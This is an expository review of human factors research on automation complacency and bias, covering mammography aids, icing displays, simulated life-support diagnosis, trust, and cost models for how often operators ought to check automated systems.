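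When an aid gives many false alarms, its silence can be stronger evidence than its alarms. Designers who fear a missed problem often set an aid to respond to the slightest suspicion, so it flags many normal cases as well. Early studies of ImageChecker found that it marked about 90 per cent of cancers but put an average of about two marks on every case. If an aid marks nine in ten films with cancer and three in four films without, a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by only 0.9/0.75, or 1.2, which makes it very weak evidence. The absence of marks multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.25, or 0.4, which is a much larger change. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that something like this happened in mammography, and that readers learned to use the absence of marks as evidence, although the tool's designers had probably not expected it.

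Research on warning systems uses "compliance" for acting when an alert appears and "reliance" for holding back when none does. Frequent false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while frequent misses mainly reduce reliance. If an aid gives many false alarms but few misses, people can therefore doubt its alerts and still trust its silence, which is dangerous when it misses something.

Evidence of this kind also goes out of date. In each set of 60 cases in the British trial, the tool had left 1 or 2 cancers and 6 to 11 normal cases unmarked. A reader could reasonably learn that an unmarked film was usually normal. In the later set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and the readers had no warning of the change. Software updates, new equipment or a different group of patients could cause a similar change in ordinary use.

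When the aid marks nothing, a reader can miss an abnormality in at least two ways. The reader may stop searching too early and never notice it, or may notice a faint abnormality, take the absence of marks as evidence that it is harmless, and decide against a recall. Alberdi and colleagues had reason to think that readers also made the second kind of error, and the fall in recalls of healthy women is consistent with this. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) later warned that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of such errors. Managers tend to respond to over-reliance with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. For example, an instruction to search the whole film would not help a reader who had already found the abnormality and dismissed it.

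### Advice about what to do

An automated aid that stays silent gives a person no help, while one that gives wrong advice also points them towards the wrong action. Icing is a severe test for pilots because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft stall but require nearly opposite responses, and the pilot has little time to work out which it is.

Sarter and Schroeder, in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001), had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing the icing problem the aid had detected, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it. Pilots with either display handled the icing better than the unaided pilots when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance most when it came as a command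 and when the type of icing was unfamiliar to the pilot. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers should consider status displays unless they can count on a perfectly reliable aid.

The aided pilots did worse than pilots who had no aid, so the wrong information must have replaced correct judgements they would otherwise have made. This would happen more easily with unfamiliar icing, because a pilot who has never encountered a condition has little experience to check the display against.

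The difference between the two displays is less certain. Each group had nine pilots, and McGuirl and Sarter did not find the difference again in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), which tested an icing aid that used a neural network. They mainly wanted to know whether pilots use an aid better if it continually shows its level of confidence, a possible remedy for wrong advice. One of them had also worked on the original study, so unfamiliarity with its methods probably does not explain the different result.

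Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar difference outside aviation, in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people had to decide quickly which of their own units should engage which enemy target. One version of the aid only organised the relevant information. Three others also recommended choices, in varying detail. The aid was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

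Reliable support of any kind made people faster. With the more reliable aid, wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of people's decisions more than wrong information did. With the less reliable aid, both kinds of error hurt performance. Wrong advice did the most harm when it came as a recommendation from an aid that was usually right. This pattern resembles the effect of reliability on monitoring. Like most of the monitoring experiments, this one cannot show how large the harm becomes when an aid is 99 per cent reliable.

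These results may differ because the tasks required different amounts of thinking between receiving the information and acting on it. In the targeting task, people who had the distances and unit types still had to compare the options, and could notice an anomaly while doing so. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail only has to recall the procedure for tail ice, so a wrong status report may be nearly as harmful as a wrong command. None of the three experiments tested this explanation directly.

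Rovira and colleagues advised that users be able to inspect the raw data when designers cannot guarantee reliable recommendations. But the students in Skitka's study had raw data on the screen, knew that it was always correct, and still followed 65 per cent of the recommendations that contradicted it. They may not have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked without taking in the readings.

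## Why do operators miss failures that are in plain view?

Eye trackers and logs of mouse clicks can show whether a person who missed a failure ever looked at the evidence. Researchers have found that some did not look and others looked without noticing anything wrong. Why people look less often or less attentively is harder to establish. They may be busy with other work, trust the machine, have stopped expecting failures, or feel that the machine shares the responsibility. Several of these explanations can be true of the same operator, so the most useful evidence comes from situations where they predict different behavior.

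### Competing work

People with several tasks tend to attend to the ones they do by hand and neglect the one the machine does. This fits the 1993 flight simulation, in which volunteers missed many failures only when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. They saw the target drift away as soon as they neglected the tracking, but a neglected gauge went back to normal by itself.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which controllers would share decisions with pilots. A computer aid helped the controllers detect conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, with an imperfect aid, they were worse at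 detecting one particular conflict than when they worked by hand. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that those who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than those who caught them.

Looking less is a plausible but unproven reason for the misses, because the experimenters did not control how much each person looked. A tired controller, for example, might look at the screen less and also be slower to recognise a conflict. Merritt and colleagues list two other eye-tracking studies with similar results, one of them by Bagheri and Jamieson. Newer work on the same kind of task has also found harm from wrong aids. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports that people looking for air traffic conflicts made more errors with an incorrect aid than with no aid.

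Reports from real flights also point to distraction. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents reported to a US aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992. People most often lost situation awareness because they failed to monitor something. The most common reason for that failure was distraction by another task, while over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. One of Gawron's examples is the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972 after its crew, busy with a landing-gear light, did not notice it was descending. Not all 143 incidents involved automation, and pilots may find it easier to admit to being busy than to trusting a machine too much.

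A decision aid can itself distract operators. In one simulation of controller teams, more automation shifted a team member's attention from the radar to the aid's display, whereas heavier traffic shifted it towards the radar.

### Looking without seeing

Moving gauges to where people are already looking did not solve the problem of missed failures in two 1997 studies. Duley and colleagues laid the automated gauges over the tracking task, and people still monitored them poorly. Singh and others moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, which did not solve the problem either. People can therefore fail to attend to a gauge that is close to where they are looking. However, neither change guaranteed that people looked directly at a failing gauge, since a volunteer can follow a moving target without looking at a pointer beside it.

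*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) has a better record of what people looked at. Engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, an automated aid named the fault, and the student ordered a repair. Each tank level, flow rate and graph stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses. The students had spent a day learning the system and passed a test on it. The experimenters had told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

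In the first experiment, 42 students used some version of the aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The logs showed that 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to detect the mistake. Students who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who rejected it slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis.

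In the second experiment, the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven of 88 students accepted the diagnosis. Five of these had opened all the necessary readings, but four of the five could not report them correctly. Three said that the flow of nitrogen was normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble remembering.

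Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the data that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at. In the second experiment, only one student remembered the contradictory readings and followed the aid anyway, so it seems few students knowingly overruled the evidence.

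The students took the memory test after making their decision, and the decision may have altered what they remembered. Mosier's pilots remembered signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown. But the timing data from the first experiment do not depend on memory, and a student who had noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it. The proportion of people who look at the information but miss the contradiction may also vary between groups. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the checks.

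These students don't quite fit the usual picture of a complacent operator. A supervisor who checked the click logs would have concluded that 11 of the 18 had done their job, because they had opened the right readings. But they had not properly compared those readings with the diagnosis.

### Trust

People who trust a machine have a reason to watch it less closely. In their 2004 review of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude that guides but does not fully determine how much people rely on a machine. A person may distrust an aid but have no time to check it.

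Evidence is mixed on whether people who report more trust in automation monitor it less well. Bailey and Scerbo found such a link, but Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that "complacency" described their volunteers, partly because of the trust measurements they took. Even where the link exists, poor monitoring may lead to more trust, rather than the reverse. Volunteers in the flight simulation did not find out about the failures they missed, so the machine seemed more reliable to poor monitors than it was, and they may have trusted it more for that reason.

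Researchers can instead infer trust from what people do, such as whether they use an aid or accept its output without checking. This behavioural trust can differ from what people state on a questionnaire. Victor Riley, whose work Gawron also reviews, had students sort characters into letters and numbers, a simple task they could hand over to an automated system. The students did not use the system less after it failed. In a similar experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

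In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues measured both students' trust ratings and how thoroughly they checked the aid's diagnoses. Trust ratings fell sharply among students who met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one. Their checking did not fall back as their trust recovered. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92 per cent among students who had not seen the aid fail. A manager relying on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly expected the two groups' checking to become more alike.

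Behavioural measures of trust match what operators do more closely, but they cannot explain it. If trusting an aid is defined as not checking it, then saying that people fail to check because they trust it is circular. Trust can explain missed failures only if researchers measure it separately from checking, and these separate measures predict monitoring only some of the time.

### Rare failures

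Operators may also miss failures because they seldom encounter them. Part of the problem is the vigilance decrement, which researchers have observed in people monitoring computer networks for intruders, supervising semi-automated trains and watching industrial processes. The decrement cannot account for most of the misses in the flight simulation, because it typically appears during long watches with nothing else to do, and volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly every failure. It better explains the results of Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic study, in which students with and without the aid missed aircraft pairs only in the last half-hour.

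People can also miss something because it is rare, even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-ray images of luggage. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something rare. Let *p* be the share of pictures that contain a target, and suppose that missing a target is exactly as bad as reporting one that is not there. To make the fewest mistakes, a searcher should report a target only if

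(how likely the evidence is with a target) / (how likely it is without one) > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

When half of the pictures contain a target, this ratio has to exceed 1. When one in 100 does, it has to exceed 99.

Searchers can miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. For example, a searcher might miss 7 per cent of targets and raise a false alarm on 7 per cent of empty pictures when half of the pictures contain a target. If only one picture in 100 contained a target, this searcher would make the fewest mistakes by missing about half of the targets and raising a false alarm on about one in 800 empty pictures, on the standard assumption that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve. Over 10,000 pictures, total mistakes would fall from about 700 to about 65, but missed targets would rise from seven to over 50. This would be a terrible result at an airport, where a miss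 is much worse than a false alarm. Wolfe's searchers moved in the same direction, but not as far.

Demanding more evidence can be distinguished from inattention by the errors that result. A person who demands more evidence misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms, while a person who takes in less of the picture tends to make more of both errors. The mammogram readers in Alberdi's study followed the first pattern when the aid left a film unmarked, calling back fewer women with cancer and also fewer healthy women. Manzey's students fit the second pattern better, since most of those who had opened all the readings could not say what they showed.

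The effects of rarity and automation are hard to separate, because automation makes problems rare for the operator. Skitka's unaided students had to find all 100 events, while the aided students had to find only the six that the aid did not announce. Some of the gap between 3 and 41 per cent may therefore have come from rarity, and the aided students might have done badly even if they had never relied on the aid. A better test would include unaided people with only those six events to find. Rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because Bagheri and Jamieson's volunteers did much better with changing automation than with constant automation when both groups had the same number of failures to find.

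### Sharing the job with a machine

People often try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. An operator might treat the machine as a colleague and assume that it will catch whatever they miss. In Skitka's data, people who felt relieved of responsibility tended to make more errors, which fits this idea but is only a correlation.

Other results are hard to explain this way. The 1993 volunteers who had only the gauges to watch also shared that job with an automated routine, yet they missed almost no failures. Manzey's students opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings, so they had not left the checking to the aid.

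A sense of shared responsibility may matter more when people are busy and have to decide what to neglect. When the 1993 experimenters told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel, a busy person could easily have taken this as a division of labour.

### Are some people more prone to complacency?

If some people are consistently worse at monitoring automation, employers could screen for them. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire for this purpose, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, in the early 1990s. People rate how far they agree with statements about automation, such as that cash machines save time compared with a bank teller.

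In a 2001 NASA study summarised by Gawron, Prinzel and colleagues tested the scale on 40 undergraduates. The students monitored an automated system for failures while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored in the top half on the scale were worse at monitoring. Prinzel and colleagues concluded that personality is related to whether someone becomes complacent, a stronger conclusion than the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey supports.

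The study's other results raise doubts about what the scale measures. Students with high scores were also worse at tracking. If they had neglected the gauges because they trusted the automation, they should have had more attention left for the target. Scores on the scale also correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with one about proneness to boredom. The scale may have picked out people who were generally inattentive, or less interested in the experiment.

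Merritt and colleagues thought the old questionnaire had too many questions about trust in particular technologies and too few about monitoring. They wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload and analysed responses from 475 online workers. The statements fell into two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about attitudes to monitoring it. Only the monitoring statements were significantly related to how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations, with a correlation of −0.42, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the answers. People who say they value checking might be expected to say they would check, and the study did not observe anyone monitoring a real system. Merritt and colleagues suggested eye tracking as a stronger test.

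Manzey and colleagues also saw signs of individual differences, because most students never accepted a wrong diagnosis, even if they had not seen the aid fail. But each student met at most two wrong diagnoses. If every student had a one in five chance of being fooled each time, about one in five would accept the wrong diagnosis, and they would look like a vulnerable minority. To find out whether some people really are more vulnerable, experimenters would have to test the same people on many failures, which would make failures less rare and might teach participants to expect them.

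### The integrated model

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that complacency and most automation bias come from the same problem of attention. In their model, a person's attitudes and the machine's properties, such as its reliability, make complacency more or less likely. Workload, competing tasks and the operator's state then influence whether attention shifts away from the automated task. The operator may look less often, or look without processing the information, and so make an omission or commission error if the automation fails.

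The model also includes a feedback loop in which an operator who checks less and suffers no harm learns that checking is unnecessary, and so checks even less. Some researchers call this learned carelessness. Noticing a failure leads the operator to check more.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues was partly a test of this feedback, and they concluded that their results as a whole supported the model, which Manzey had helped develop. Noticing a failure had a clear effect. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis accepted another at the end of the session, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

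The evidence for learned carelessness was much weaker. Under the model, errors should be more common after a longer run of correct diagnoses. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 accepted it after 20. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one expected. The students' trust rose during the longer run, but they did not check the necessary readings significantly less. In the first experiment, students did gradually stop opening readings that were useful but not essential.

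These sessions lasted about two hours at most, and Manzey and colleagues pointed out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work. A longer study could therefore still find learned carelessness. The model as a whole would be harder to contradict, because it allows personal, situational and technical causes to combine in almost any way. The model also does not weight these causes, so it cannot predict how often a particular operator will miss a failure.

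## Is it a mistake to check reliable automation less often?

Operators with other work to do can have a good reason to check a reliable machine less often, because most checks find nothing and each takes time from a task that may need it more. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki used this point to criticize research on complacency. They argued that an operator should divide attention according to how likely each part of a system is to fail. An operator who does this perfectly will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

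They also objected that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when poor design might be at fault. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance about accident investigations, quotes the passage and also warns that the word is a convenient label. It describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005. The most common classification was "complacency and over familiarity", which applied in 75 per cent of cases, so many that it does little to explain any one of them.

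Inagaki (2010), in *Safety and Peace of Mind in Human-Machine Collaborations*, distinguished reliance from over-trust. He argued that relying on something that deserves trust is natural and that the lighter workload justifies it. Over-trust means believing that a machine meets the conditions for trust when it does not. To meet them, the machine must, among other things, perform consistently and be understandable to its user. Whether an operator over-trusts a machine therefore depends on the machine as well as on the operator's behaviour.

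### How often an ideal operator would look

Moray and Inagaki proposed judging operators by how often they look at each instrument. By this standard, operators are complacent only if they look less often than an ideal operator would. In a 2003 article, Moray called the ideal behaviour "eutactic" and used "scepticism" for looking too often, which wastes attention that other tasks need. Researchers have to record where people look to apply this standard, because both complacent and ideal operators could have low detection rates.

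The ideal rate for checking a gauge that moves all the time is 2*W* readings a second, where *W* is the most times its pointer swings back and forth in a second. That is enough to reconstruct the pointer's movement. A pointer that takes at least ten seconds to swing back and forth therefore needs a reading about every five seconds. People check less regularly than this, and whether they look at a dial depends partly on its pointer's angle and speed.

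The formula is little use for rare failures, because a healthy machine may show a steady reading for months and then jump. The ideal rate then depends on how often failures happen and how much they cost while nobody has noticed them. Suppose that a failure occurs on average once every *M* hours and costs *k* an hour until someone finds it. The operator checks every *T* hours, each check costs *c*, and a check always finds a failure. A failure then lasts *T*/2 hours on average, so

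cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *kT*/(2*M*),

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*cM*/*k*).

Suppose a check costs £1 and an unnoticed failure costs £50 an hour. If failures occur every 100 hours on average, the cheapest schedule is one check every two hours. If they occur every 10,000 hours, it is one check every 20 hours. The ideal operator therefore checks a tenth as often when failures are a hundred times rarer. If an experimenter counts a failure as detected only when the operator finds it within an hour, this operator will detect 50 per cent of the more frequent failures and 5 per cent of the rarer ones, without making a mistake in either case.

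Few real settings provide the numbers for such a calculation. Even in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows exactly how often failures will occur, it is unclear how much a missed failure matters. A volunteer loses nothing when a simulated gauge stays out of range, so one could argue that the best strategy is never to check it.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson, who had repeated the experiment on constant and changing reliability, tried to define the ideal way to divide attention among the tasks in the flight simulation. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing it, and the same one had the lowest penalty however reliable the automation was. This is surprising if operators should look less often at machines that rarely fail. A short deadline could explain it, because anyone who means to catch every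 fault that lasts ten seconds has to look at least every ten seconds, whether faults are common or rare.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, but they improved over time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse with time. The result also poses a problem for Moray and Inagaki, because these people were not ideal monitors. Bailey, by contrast, had found that people got worse at monitoring highly reliable systems as they gained experience, but he measured what they detected, not how efficiently they monitored.

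### Checking a diagnosis against the evidence

Manzey and colleagues avoided having to determine the ideal checking rate by using a task in which a complete check is easy to define. In their life-support simulation, a student who has not opened all the necessary readings has not verified the diagnosis, however often the automation fails. An experiment on training used the same measure.

This is a good answer to the charge that researchers infer complacency from missed failures alone, but it doesn't settle whether operators should check completely every time. If the aid is right on 999 diagnoses in 1,000 and a repair is easy to reverse, a sensible engineer might verify one diagnosis in ten. Manzey's students were wrong to skip readings mainly because the experimenters had told them to check. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* broke a rule of good seamanship when they took every position from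 one source. In both cases, someone other than the operator had already decided how much checking was enough.

Measuring checks against the necessary evidence also leaves out people who look without noticing, as many of Manzey's students did.

### When a check is worth making

The decision to check a single case comes down to a simple rule. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the automation has failed, *d* is the chance that a check finds the failure, *L* is the loss that finding it avoids, and *c* is the cost of checking. If the operator checks every case, *d* is the same as the detection rate.

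Suppose software reads invoices for a company and gets one in 100 wrong. An error costs £200 on average. A clerk can check an invoice in one minute, which costs 50p, and finds 90 per cent of errors. Each check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × £200, or £1.80, so the clerk should check every invoice. A new version then gets one in 1,000 wrong. Each check now saves an average of 18p and still costs 50p, so the clerk should stop.

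The clerk's detection rate falls from 90 per cent to zero, but the number of errors that reach the company's accounts does not change. Before, one invoice in 100 had an error and the clerk missed a tenth of them. Now only one invoice in 1,000 has an error and the clerk misses them all. The company also saves the clerk's time.

The rule explains why volunteers in the flight simulation missed many failures only when they had other work. With nothing else to do, they lost almost nothing by looking at the gauges, so even an unlikely failure was worth looking for. Those who also had to track a target tracked it less well whenever they glanced at the gauges.

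Other results don't fit the idea that people check automation as often as is worthwhile. In the 1993 experiment, people with constant low reliability had three and a half times as many failures to find as people with constant high reliability, but they didn't detect a significantly larger share. Someone weighing the effort of checking against its benefit should have looked more often when failures were more common. Bagheri and Jamieson did find that people caught a larger share of failures at the low setting, but their volunteers with changing reliability also did much better than those with constant high reliability when failures were equally common. Uncertainty could justify some of that difference, since anyone who has seen the automation get worse has reason to suspect that it will do so again, but nobody has shown that it justifies all of it.

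### When the chance of failure is unknown

The clerk could apply the rule because the example gave the error rate. Operators usually have to estimate *p* from experience, and a run of successes is weaker evidence than it feels. After *n* cases without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The clerk should stop checking when *p* falls below 1 in 360, but to establish that, the clerk must first check about 1,080 invoices in a row, carefully enough to catch any error, and find none.

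An operator who stops checking also stops learning whether *p* has changed. Even one who keeps checking will underestimate *p* if some failures go unnoticed. At the high setting of the flight simulation, a volunteer who caught a third of the routine's misses would see it fail on about one malfunction in 24, and would think it 96 per cent reliable when it was 87.5 per cent. People do not always err in this direction, since Skitka's students thought their aid announced fewer events than it did.

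The chance of failure also varies from case to case. Inagaki described a driver who sees a car's adaptive cruise control handle a situation well day after day, then meets one that looks the same but is beyond the system's abilities. The earlier successes are weak evidence about the new situation, but the driver may not recognise that it is new. Inagaki thought over-trust would be less common with systems that act only in emergencies, such as automatic collision braking, because drivers seldom see them work and few people would trust their lives to a machine they had never seen in action. This was reasoning about likely behaviour, and he called for careful study.

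People may judge a risk from very little experience. Aerossurance describes a team of track workers near Doncaster who, in May 2015, walked back from their work site while trains were still running, without incident. After lunch they assumed they could do the same again, and had a near miss with a train. The case did not involve automation, but the workers based their estimate of the danger on a single safe walk.

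### When the loss is catastrophic

A very large *L* makes the rule almost useless if *p* is uncertain. Imagine that a failure would cost £1 billion, a check costs £200, and a check finds 90 per cent of failures. If the chance of failure is one in 10,000, a check is worth £90,000 and skipping it would be reckless. If the chance is one in ten million, a check is worth only £90, which is less than it costs. Operators cannot learn from experience in time which estimate is right, because confirming the lower one would take about 30 million cases without a failure.

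Averages are also a less useful guide when one loss can end the enterprise. A company can absorb an occasional misread invoice, but a passenger killed in a crash gets no benefit from the money the airline saved on checks. An airline might therefore choose to minimise the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. Taken literally, that policy requires the crew to check everything constantly, which they cannot do because attention given to one catastrophic risk is unavailable for another.

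Fixed rules about checking are a practical compromise. If officers must compare two independent positions every hour, a tired officer does not have to estimate the chance that the GPS is wrong. Such rules also address a conflict of interest that the formula leaves out. The officer does the work of checking, while passengers and owners bear most of the loss if a failure is missed, so an officer who considers only their own interests will check too little.

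Another weakness of the rule is that a lower *d* makes a check less worthwhile, which gives people who check badly more reason not to check. In Manzey's first experiment, 11 students made a complete check and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 24 students rejected it. Even if all 24 had made complete checks, only 69 per cent of complete checks would have worked. A manager would do better to ask why the checks fail and whether a clearer display would raise *d*.

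### Whether missed failures cancel the gain

A system with more reliable automation may be safer even if its operator trusts the automation too much. The share of all faults that both the automation and the operator miss is (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*), where *r* is the automation's reliability and *d* is the operator's detection rate. In the 1993 experiment, operators detected 33 per cent of automation failures when reliability was constant. At that rate, both the automation and the operator missed about 8 per cent of malfunctions (0.125 × 0.67) at the high reliability setting and about 29 per cent (0.4375 × 0.67) at the low one.

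Parasuraman and colleagues did not report these two products, and the 33 per cent is an average over both settings. But the conclusion holds however that average is split. In the least favourable case, the six people at the high setting would have caught nothing and the six at the low setting 66 per cent. The shares getting past both the automation and the person would then be 12.5 per cent at the high setting and about 15 per cent at the low one.

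The automation looks less useful when compared with manual monitoring. Volunteers who monitored the gauges by hand missed under 30 per cent of malfunctions, and those in this experiment missed very few during practice. The low setting therefore gave them no clear benefit on the gauges, and the high setting helped only if they would otherwise have missed more than 8 per cent. Either setting did leave them more attention for the tracking and fuel tasks.

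At higher reliability, the operator's miss rate has to rise more to cancel the gain from better automation. Automation that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability fails a tenth as often, so more failures get through only if the miss rate rises more than tenfold. The table shows what share of failures an operator would have to catch with the better automation so that no more get through than before.

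| Share of failures caught at 99% reliability | Uncaught failures per 10,000 cases | Share the operator must catch at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | None |
| 90% | 10 | None |
| 95% | 5 | 50% |
| 98% | 2 | 80% |

If better automation cuts failures from 100 to 10 per 10,000 cases, an operator who already missed more than one failure in ten will let fewer through than before, even if they now catch none. The danger of losing the gain is greatest where supervision was excellent. A team that used to catch 98 per cent of failures and now catches 70 per cent will let through three per 10,000 cases instead of two.

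All these figures are shares of a fixed number of cases, but a hospital or factory that trusts its new automation may use it far more widely. If reliability rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent and the automation handles 20 times as many cases, it will produce twice as many failures, which operators will have to catch while expecting fewer.

### Aids that are worse than none

In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to find the point at which an imperfect aid stops being useful. They fitted a line relating an aid's benefit to its reliability and found that the benefit fell to zero at about 70 per cent reliability. Below that, people did worse with an aid than with none. The low setting of the flight simulation, 56.25 per cent, is well below this threshold.

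The figure is an average over different tasks, so designers should not treat it as a cutoff. In one experiment, people did better with an alarm that missed some faults than they did by hand, even when the alarm was only 69 per cent reliable. But at that level they had to work harder at monitoring and did worse on another task.

Such a threshold is evidence against the idea that people monitor ideally, because an ideal operator could ignore a bad aid and do no worse than without it, except for the small distraction it caused. Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability affected performance more strongly when people had a heavy workload. They suggested that busy people depended on the imperfect aid to save effort for their other tasks. Moray and Inagaki could reply that this is a sensible trade if the other tasks matter more. To test that, researchers would need to measure performance on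 all the tasks together and value each one, which brings back the problem of defining costs.

### Choosing between a person and a machine

Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman approached the problem from the designer's side in *Human Versus Automation in Responding to Failures* (2000). They used expected value, the average result over many cases, to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The comparison has to include false alarms as well as misses. If a detector misses a share *m* of failures and raises a false alarm in a share *f* of normal cases, then

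expected cost per case = *p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*,

where *p* is the chance of a failure, *L* is the cost of a miss and *F* is the cost of a false alarm. The designer works this out for the person and for the machine and chooses the cheaper.

Suppose a miss costs £100,000 and a false alarm costs £500. A machine misses 10 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal cases. A person misses only 2 per cent of failures but raises a false alarm in 12 per cent of normal cases. If one case in 100 is a failure, the machine's errors cost an average of about £125 a case and the person's about £79, so the person should do the job. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, the machine's errors cost about £35 a case and the person's about £62, so the machine should do it. The error rates are the same, but rarer failures mean fewer costly misses, while the person's false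 alarms cost almost as much as before. The two cost the same when about one case in 230 is a failure.

This method gives the right answer only if the designer uses the right miss rate. A person who misses 2 per cent of failures when they are common may miss far more after months of uneventful work. If the miss rate rises to 10 per cent, the person has no advantage at any failure rate, because the machine misses no more failures and raises fewer false alarms. A designer who measured the miss rate on alert volunteers, with a failure every few minutes, could therefore give the job to a person who will do it worse than the machine.

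## Does more autonomous automation make its failures harder to handle?

When automation breaks down, operators who had handed more of the task over to it tend to do that task worse by hand. The evidence for this is moderate and comes mostly from students in laboratories. The best-known evidence has little bearing on whether a higher degree of automation also makes silent failures harder to notice.

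In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment that influenced much of the later work. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and varied how much control people kept. When the expert system failed, people who had relied on it took longer to decide for themselves. Slow decisions were associated with poor situation awareness, and people who had kept more control lost less awareness. Manzey and colleagues report that the greatest loss occurred in a group whose system proposed a decision and carried it out once the person agreed.

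Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone planning a route has to compare roads and reject some, while someone approving a route can do so without comparing any. Their result concerns the speed of decisions, not their quality.

Endsley and David Kaber later tested many ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people took part. When the computer carried out the actions, people performed better in normal operation but recovered worse after a failure. This suggests that the harm may depend on which part of the task the machine takes over, as well as on how much it does.

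### Three aids with the same diagnoses

The best single test comes from Manzey's simulated life-support system, in which students diagnosed and repaired faults. In the first experiment, 14 students worked by hand and three groups of 14 each used a different aid. The diagnosis aid only named the fault. The recommendation aid also listed the actions to take. The execution aid carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. All three aids gave the same diagnoses and were equally reliable, so any difference between the aided groups came from the degree of automation.

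Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids helped in the middle three. A repair took a minute, during which oxygen and pressure had to stay within range. The execution aid controlled them for its users, while the other students did this themselves.

The execution aid was the most useful while it worked. Its users ordered the correct repair after an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with 28.3 seconds for the diagnosis aid and 28.5 for the recommendation aid. The oxygen level was out of range for an average of 103 seconds with the execution aid, 143 with the diagnosis aid and 138 with the recommendation aid. Users of the execution aid were also better at remembering a side task, a regular carbon dioxide reading, as soon as the aid came on.

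In the last block, the students who had used the diagnosis or recommendation aid controlled the oxygen considerably better than in the first block, as expected after hours of practice. The students who had used the execution aid had missed that practice and did slightly worse than in the first block. All the groups could still diagnose faults, on average faster than at the start, so the loss was confined to the manual skill that the machine had taken over.

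Manzey and colleagues described these signs as weak. The difference was statistically significant only for control of the oxygen, in a comparison that pooled the users of the two less automated aids. They also lost four students' oxygen data to technical problems. Still, the design isolated the degree of automation better than most, and the result makes sense.

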